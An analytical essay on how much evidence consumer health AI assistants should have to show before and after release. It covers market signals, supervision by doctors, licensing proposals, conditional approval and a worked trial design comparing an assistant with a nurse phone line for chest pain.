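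One customer sued DoNotPay because some of the documents he had ordered were too badly drafted to use, and the company agreed to settle. The fault was obvious as soon as he needed the documents. A customer whose contract is usable but has one weak clause may discover the problem only in a dispute years later, or never.

### Where public use supplied the evidence

| Product | What supplied the main evidence | Time taken | Contribution of ordinary use |
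|---|---|---|---|
| Babylon | Academics' reviews, and tests by a doctor and a rival | Two days for the first critique | No published data on outcomes |
| 23andMe | Laboratory and comprehension studies that the FDA required | Over seven years from first sale to first authorisation | Very little on accuracy |
| Mole apps | Researchers' tests on moles with a known diagnosis | At least three years on sale before the FTC acted | Very little |
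| Apple Watch | ECG checks after alerts | About two years from first enrolment to publication | Most of the evidence on whether alerts were correct |
| DoNotPay | An FTC investigation | About three years for customers who joined in 2021 | At least one customer's lawsuit |

Only Apple got good evidence from its customers, and it did so by enrolling them in a study. The customers had agreed to take part, the researchers had decided in advance how to check an alert, and the watch recorded when each alert occurred. An ECG could then show within days whether the alert was right. Apple had so many customers that it easily found 2,161 people with an alert, but it still needed these arrangements to test the alerts, and most of those people were not checked.

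Researchers could have run a similar study of the mole apps, with a biopsy in place of the ECG. It would have been harder, because users would have needed an examination and some of them minor surgery. For Babylon's chatbot, researchers would have needed a different check for almost every complaint.

In November 2026, Apple began recruiting 200,000 Americans for a study of how people use conversational health AI, with technology from OpenEvidence, according to Landi (2026), in *HLTH26*. Recruiting users is again likely to be easier than checking what medical conditions they had.

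### Does the market expose false claims?

Supporters of early release can argue that a bad product won't last because customers will leave, reviewers will warn others, and competitors will publish unflattering tests. Some of this happened. Ada's researchers tested Babylon's app, and a dissatisfied customer sued DoNotPay.

But customers can only penalize a product for faults they can see. Much medical advice is what economists call a credence good, meaning that buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Suppose 1,000 people photograph a mole, five of them have melanoma, and an app tells all 1,000 that their risk is low. The app detects no melanomas, but it is right for 995 users, who have good reason to review it well. The other five may never connect a later diagnosis with the app.

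Investors are not necessarily better judges. They valued Babylon at billions of dollars three years after the *Lancet* letter, although the company had not run a trial in patients to answer the letter's main objection. Babylon's collapse does not show whether the chatbot was accurate, since a company with an accurate product can still fail by spending too much. For example, 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, years after the FDA accepted the evidence for its reports. It had suffered a large data breach, and most customers had no reason to buy a second test.

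Competitors can judge quality better than customers, but they choose what to test and have an interest in the result. They also have little reason to expose a weakness their own products share. If every company's chatbot tends to miss severe asthma, no company gains by publicizing it.

Market success is better evidence about things people can judge for themselves. People who ask ChatGPT about health can tell whether it explains a blood test clearly and saves them a wait, and many presumably come back because it does.

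## How much should be shown before release, and how much can wait?

Customers often can't tell good medical advice from bad, which is a strong reason to require evidence before a health assistant goes on sale. But good evidence can take years to collect, and people fall ill in the meantime. How much a company should have to prove in advance depends on what its users would do without the product, and on how easily researchers could still test the company's claims after release.

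### The case for early release

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel begin *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026) with the shortage of doctors in the United States, where supply is tightening and demand is growing. Bergman told Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI which helps existing doctors work faster can't make up for tens of thousands of missing ones. He thinks only AI that handles some care with little or no supervision adds enough capacity. One example of the shortage is a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians, whose patients wait weeks or drive for hours.

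Testing an assistant for two years before those patients can use it protects them from its bad advice, but also withholds advice that would have helped them. The people harmed by the delay are hard to identify, because nobody can tell whom the product would have sent to hospital in time. Companies also replace their models faster than researchers can finish trials, so a strict rule could keep every model off the market until it was obsolete.

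Supporters of early release can also argue that critics compare AI with an ideal doctor. In Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), an interview for a trade magazine, Emanuel said that doctors' rate of misdiagnosis is high but nobody knows exactly how high. Regulators don't usually demand randomised trials of other medical AI either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the FDA authorised 258 AI devices in 2025, and that only 2.4% of those with clinical studies had data from randomised trials. But a professional normally stands between those devices and the patient, so they are a poor precedent for an assistant that people use alone.

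### Would a supervising doctor make the AI worse?

Many people would accept medical AI sooner if a doctor checked its work. In August 2026, Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that such checks may soon harm patients. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, names five tasks at which they say AI already rivals or outperforms doctors: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to be ready to do some, perhaps many, kinds of medical work on its own by 2030.

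Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises their evidence, including Microsoft's 2025 result and the test of Google's AMIE with actors. Raters in the AMIE test approved of how it drew out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for the doctors. In another study, o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of the 302 they were given. Of the four studies cited, only the small insulin trial treated real patients, who reached their best dose in a median of 15 days with an AI and more than 56 days with usual care.

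The claim about supervision rests partly on a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Pairing people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but worsened them when the AI was better. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* gives three medical examples. Two come from Goh and colleagues, who tested GPT-4 on a handful of written cases, and the third is the Google study by McDuff and colleagues.

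| Study | Doctors | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 (diagnosis, six cases) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 (management, five cases) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 (diagnosis, 302 cases) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

In all three studies, the doctors did better with AI than without it, but the AI alone did at least as well as the doctors using it. In the management study, the difference between the AI alone and the doctors using it was under one point.

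A simple calculation shows how a careful doctor can make a good AI worse. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right, *c* the probability that the doctor corrects a wrong answer, and *w* the probability that the doctor wrongly overrules a right one:

accuracy of the pair = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Suppose the doctor corrects half of the AI's mistakes (*c* = 0.5) and wrongly overrules 3% of its right answers (*w* = 0.03). If the AI is right 90% of the time (*a* = 0.9), the pair is right 92.3% of the time. If the AI improves to 99%, the pair reaches only 96.5%, because the few mistakes the doctor corrects are outnumbered by the right answers the doctor overrules. The doctor makes the pair more accurate than the AI alone only while (1 − *a*)*c* is larger than *aw*.

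The formula also counts all mistakes equally. A doctor who introduces three harmless errors and stops a fatal one lowers the accuracy but probably helps the patients. The formula also assumes that the AI and the doctor both start from true facts. A reader commenting on a post by the oncologist Prasad points out that somebody had already checked and arranged the facts in the written cases, which left the doctors little to correct. In a clinic, the doctor may be the only one checking whether the record is right. The reader cites a 2025 experiment in which 50% to 82% of leading models' outputs repeated or elaborated on a false detail planted in clinical material.

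The essay's argument creates a problem for consumer assistants, because someone who types symptoms at home and decides what to do with the reply is also a person paired with an AI. In the Oxford experiment, the models did much better alone than with people using them. If people who know less than the AI worsen its results, a high score for the AI alone is a poor reason to expect good results at home.

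### Who wrote the essay, and how others replied

Three of the four authors have financial ties to health or AI companies. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which sells primary care that uses AI. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and was an early investor in OpenAI. Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings, according to *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile commentary in The Medical Republic. The Medical Republic also reports that the journal's press release called this opinion piece a "peer-reviewed study" and that *Forbes* presented it as new research.

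Prasad replied that most *JAMA* essays come from people who profit from what they recommend, and suggested that someone without a conflict should rebut each one. The authors' argument could still be right, but their interests are a reason to check which studies they chose, especially because the companies would gain from looser rules whether or not patients did.

The physician Sumant Ranji makes the most useful objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*. Ranji notes that over decades of efforts to improve, hospitals adopted many measures of good practice that were easy to record, and some had little connection with patients' health. Most of the evidence in the essay Ranji is responding to consists of such process measures. As a counterexample, Ranji cites the Kenyan trial, in which the records improved without a clear fall in treatment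 failures.

John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association (AMA), objected that some of the cited studies were unblinded simulations and that some contradicted the paper's conclusion, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), relaying a report in *Wired*. The objection about blinding does not fit the AMIE study, whose actors did not know whether they were talking to a doctor or the AI. The objection about contradictory results, which apparently refers to the Oxford experiment, is stronger. The AMA also has an interest in the dispute, since it represents the doctors whose work is at stake.

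Emanuel answered that the essay is a forecast of what AI will do four years from now. That is a fair defence of a forecast, and this one may well prove right given how fast models have improved. But a company that releases a product in 2026 exposes its users to the 2026 model. 赵 reports in *《自然》刊登研究：AI在给出诊断和治疗决策可以媲美甚至超越医生* that Google's own researchers said AMIE was not ready for real use.

The two sides disagree less about what to do next. The cardiologist Eric Topol said the claim that AI may outperform doctors is unproven because the studies did not take place in real medical practice. Emanuel told Southwick that more studies in real practice are needed, and blamed their scarcity on a lack of rules about regulation, liability and payment. American insurers have no payment category for care delivered without a clinician, according to epocrates. A hospital that wants to test autonomous AI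 may therefore have to bear the cost and the legal risk.

### The case for waiting

Trial participants learn what the researchers don't yet know, what could go wrong and how to leave. People who open a health assistant accept terms of service, which few would understand as agreeing to be a test subject. Someone with chest pain is in no state to consider those terms carefully. When people ask on behalf of a child or a parent, as they did in one in seven of Microsoft's conversations about symptoms, the person at risk may not have agreed to anything.

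Requiring research consent whenever a company offers health advice would be too strict, since adults routinely take untested advice from websites, relatives and books without formal consent. The case for requiring it is stronger when a company relies on public use as its evidence of safety, because users then bear the risk of an experiment without its protections. Obtaining consent is also practical, as Google and Apple both did so from people who joined their studies through an app.

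A company can correct a misleading explanation of a cholesterol result the next day, but a patient who waits at home with a blocked artery may lose heart muscle permanently. This favours requiring more proof before release for uses of an assistant where a mistake could cause irreversible harm. In August the AMA likewise called for oversight of generative AI in proportion to risk.

Wide release also makes later correction harder. A company can replace a faulty model overnight, much faster than it could recall a pill, but it can't take back advice that people have already followed. Investors and users who rely on the product will resist its withdrawal. Once most people use similar assistants, researchers will also struggle to find a comparison group of people who don't use them.

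Pieces in two journals favor caution. Researchers at Flinders University in Australia wrote in *Science* that good test scores are not the same as safe care, according to TUN's *Medical AI Outpaces Safety Checks, Researchers Warn*. *Nature Medicine* wrote that evidence of AI tools' value for patients "remains scarce", as Tangermann reports in *Top Medical Journal Publishes Searing Article Warning Against Medical AI*. However, scarce evidence of benefit isn't evidence of harm, so it can't by itself show that waiting is better.

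### A break-even rule

Whether release does more good than harm depends largely on who uses the product. Let *s* be the share of users who would otherwise get no care, *g* their average gain from using it, and *l* the average loss to everyone else. Both *g* and *l* must use the same unit, such as serious complications per 10,000 people. Release helps on balance if

*s* × *g* > (1 − *s*) × *l*

When *g* and *l* are both positive, this is the same as *s* > *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*). The larger the loss is relative to the gain, the larger the share of users who must be people without care.

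| Average loss to the others, compared with the gain | Share of users who must otherwise lack care |
|---|---|
| One tenth as large | More than 9% |
| Half as large | More than 33% |
| Equal | More than 50% |
| Three times as large | More than 75% |
| Ten times as large | More than 91% |

The group that loses on average includes people who use the assistant and see a doctor anyway. If they come to the appointment better prepared, *l* may be close to zero or negative. In that case, almost any gain to the others justifies release.

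Published data are little help in estimating *s*. Tangermann mentions a survey finding that millions of Americans asked chatbots for medical advice, often instead of consulting a doctor. Some of them could have had an appointment but didn't bother, and only those who could not get one count towards *s*. OpenAI's figure for questions outside clinic hours has the same problem, because someone who asks at ten in the evening may be able to see a doctor in the morning. Randomising who is offered the assistant would be more informative, since it would show how many visits to doctors the assistant replaces.

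The Oxford experiment is the best evidence on *g* because its control group used what people without a doctor would use. The chatbot users did no better than that group, which suggests that *g* was about zero for the 2024 models and the common complaints tested. If *g* is zero and *l* is positive, release does harm however many users lack care, so a shortage of doctors isn't enough to justify it. Today's assistants are probably better, but nobody has repeated the experiment with them.

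The evidence on *l* varies by illness. In the American prediabetes trial, people in the automated programme met their targets about as often as those with human coaches, which suggests almost no loss for that narrow service. If the physicians who set the answers were right, ChatGPT Health's advice on severe asthma could mean a large loss for patients who would otherwise have called a doctor.

Applying the rule once to a whole product therefore makes little sense. An assistant could pass easily for explaining blood tests and fail for chest pain, and the company could release the first function while restricting the second. The rule also adds up gains and losses across different people, so it would allow a product that slightly helped a million users and killed a few who would have lived. People can reasonably reject that even when the total is positive.

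### What a limited release can buy

Suppose 10 million people want to use an assistant. There is an 80% chance that it prevents one serious complication a year per 1,000 users, and a 20% chance that it causes two. Releasing it to everyone would either prevent 10,000 complications a year or cause 20,000. The expected result is 8,000 minus 4,000, or a net 4,000 prevented each year.

The company could instead give the product to a random 500,000 people for a year, track them and another 500,000 people without it, and release it to everyone only if it works. This prevents an expected 200 complications in the first year and 8,000 in each later year, because by then the company will have dropped the product if it was harmful. After two years the cautious plan is slightly ahead, with 8,200 complications prevented compared with 8,000 for immediate release, and its lead grows by 4,000 every year after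 that. If about 2% of people would have a complication anyway, groups of this size are large enough to detect either effect reliably, as long as the researchers can trace everyone.

But if the company could learn just as much after releasing to everyone, and would withdraw the product just as readily, releasing at once would prevent an expected 4,000 complications in the first year and 8,000 in the second, 3,800 more than the cautious plan. So the case for limiting release depends heavily on the claim that wide use destroys the comparison group or makes withdrawal unlikely. If the early evidence were worse, with a 60% chance of benefit, releasing to everyone would cause more complications than it prevented in the first year, and even the trial group would need a good reason to take part.

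### A test for superintelligence

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a July 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, aims for a general standard for medical AI. Its supplement reviews eight comparisons with doctors and nine benchmarks, and concludes that the comparisons do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care. Some of the benchmarks go well beyond exam questions. PhysicianBench gives an AI 100 long tasks in a simulated system of patient records. The tasks average 27 steps with the system's tools, and the benchmark checks how the AI finds information, reasons, acts and documents its work.

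A demanding set of tests like this would reveal weaknesses that a single score hides. According to the supplement, a model can answer multiple-choice questions almost perfectly and still be bad at revising its opinion when new facts conflict with old ones. But none of the nine benchmarks measures whether patients recover, so even perfect scores on all of them would not answer Ranji's objection.

Superintelligence would also be a poor condition for release. Requiring it would keep out assistants that could help people who have no doctor, even if those assistants fall well short of the best human care. It also wouldn't ensure that a product is good enough for the general public, because an AI that outperforms every doctor when tested by itself could still serve people badly at home. The test is better suited to judging companies' claims about their systems than to deciding which products to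 allow.

### A licence to practise

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel would treat an autonomous AI more like a new doctor. As Bergman explained to Penn LDI, it would have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and on any relevant specialist exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it did well enough, it would get a one- or two-year licence for defined tasks in one setting, such as taking histories and recommending next steps but not prescribing. A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight would certify these systems, using fees from developers.

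The exam would screen out very few models, because today's models pass such exams easily. In the Oxford experiment, exam scores also poorly predicted how well people did with a model. The supervised period is much more valuable because real patients supply the facts. But its length matters, because by the rule of three, 300 reviewed cases without a serious mistake are compatible with a true rate of 1%, and a licence based on them could cover millions of conversations.

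Licensing doctors also works partly because different doctors make different mistakes. If one doctor habitually dismisses a symptom, the harm is limited to that doctor's patients, but a model that makes the same mistake will repeat it everywhere it is used. A licence for an AI should therefore cover a particular version and require new tests when the model changes.

CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* describes an earlier proposal by Eric Bressman and colleagues to license the underlying model and specify what it may do. Bergman objects to reviewing only the model because the danger depends on where and how people use it. That is a good reason to license each use separately, but doing so is difficult for a consumer assistant. Bergman's plan gives the clinic or hospital much of the responsibility for checking the AI on its own patients and reporting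 harm. People using an assistant at home have no such institution, so the company would have to pay an independent body to do this work.

AI health companies want licensing too. GRIP's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions* reports that they are lobbying for a single federal licence to avoid different rules in every state. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would separate AI that informs from AI that acts by itself and would bar regulations meant to protect the incomes of human professionals. Preventing protectionism is sensible, but a company could use the same clause to attack a justified demand for safety data. Utah's prescription programme is the closest thing to a trial licence so far, and critics writing for Penn LDI object that it gives a machine powers for which people need years of training, exams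 and a licence.

### Conditional approval

Drug regulators sometimes let a medicine onto the market before its benefit is certain. The FDA can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious condition based on evidence that it improves a surrogate measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The maker must then confirm the benefit in further trials. In the European Union, the maker of a conditionally authorised drug must renew the authorisation every year while it completes the missing studies.

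This approach suits health assistants in one important way, because it gives early access in exchange for later evidence. Its weak point is the surrogate. The obvious surrogate for an assistant would be the accuracy of its advice, but in Kenya better process measures did not bring a measurable improvement in health. A regulator would need to choose a surrogate close to the harm, such as the share of people with a heart attack whom the assistant told to stay at home.

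Withdrawal can also be slow. The FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. It failed in a larger trial reported in 2019 but stayed on the market until 2023. A conditional approval for an AI should therefore expire on a fixed date unless the company delivers its follow-up study, so that the regulator does not have to win a dispute to end it. That study should start before release, while people without the product are still easy to find.

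### One claim: "safer than a nurse phone line for chest pain"

In Axios's *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, Whyte asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want an AI to treat them in an emergency department. A home assistant, by contrast, is meant to help people decide whether to go to one. Many health services and insurers already employ nurses to give this advice by telephone, so a nurse line is a reasonable comparison.

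A claim that an assistant is safer than doctors needs two measures. An assistant that sends everyone to hospital will never miss a heart attack, but it will waste people's time and fill emergency departments. The company should have to show that, among people whose symptoms have a dangerous cause, the assistant gives fewer of them advice that isn't urgent enough than doctors do, without sending many more of the other people to hospital. Chest pain is a good symptom to study because blood tests and scans usually identify a dangerous cause within days. Researchers would still have to follow everyone for about 30 days, including people whom both the assistant and the doctor told to stay at home.

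| Stage | Evidence due | What the company may then say |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | New private cases typed in by laypeople; a study of real callers who get the nurse's advice | How often the assistant agreed with the nurses, and how many dangerous cases each missed |
| Limited release | A randomised trial of the assistant and the nurse line among people who agreed in advance | "Safer than a nurse line", if fewer people with a dangerous cause get overly relaxed advice |
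| Afterwards | Hospital admissions and deaths in a much larger group; new tests for each model version | "Fewer deaths", only if the larger study shows it |

Before release, people who phone a nurse line could describe the same symptoms to the assistant after the call. They would follow the nurse's advice, not the assistant's, and a clinician would contact them at once if the assistant recommended more urgent care than the nurse had. Researchers could then compare both sets of advice with each caller's eventual diagnosis. If 5% of callers had symptoms with a dangerous cause, a study of 6,000 callers would include about 300 such cases. If the assistant missed 15 of them, its true miss rate would probably lie between 3% and 8%. However, these callers would have just answered a nurse's questions, so they would probably describe their symptoms better than people using the assistant at home without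 calling a nurse first.

Limited release would correct for that. People would join while they were well and be randomly assigned to get advice from either the assistant or a nurse if they later had chest pain. If nurses give overly relaxed advice to 10% of the people with a dangerous cause and the assistant does so to 5%, the trial would need about 430 such people in each group, by the usual sample-size formula. If 5% of callers have a dangerous cause, that means about 17,300 callers in all, which is large but feasible. If the assistant instead gave overly relaxed advice to 20% of the people with a dangerous cause, about 43 more people would get such advice than with nurses, so an independent committee should check the results as they arrive and be able to stop the trial.

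Evidence about deaths would have to wait until after release. If 0.5% of callers die within a month and the assistant reduces this to 0.4%, a trial would need about 70,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Requiring a trial that large before any release would probably mean never releasing the assistant. A company could collect the data during a staged release, if it keeps a randomly chosen comparison group and arranges access to hospital and death records beforehand.

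The follow-up also has to include people who would never have phoned a nurse. Suppose 1,000 users have a dangerous cause, and without the assistant 400 would have phoned the nurse line and 600 would have called an ambulance. The assistant gives suitably urgent advice to 95% of them, and nurses would give it to 90%. If everyone follows the advice, 20 more of the 400 get emergency care, but 30 of the 600 now stay at home. The advertised claim that the assistant is safer than the nurse line is true, but its release has still left ten more people without the care they needed.
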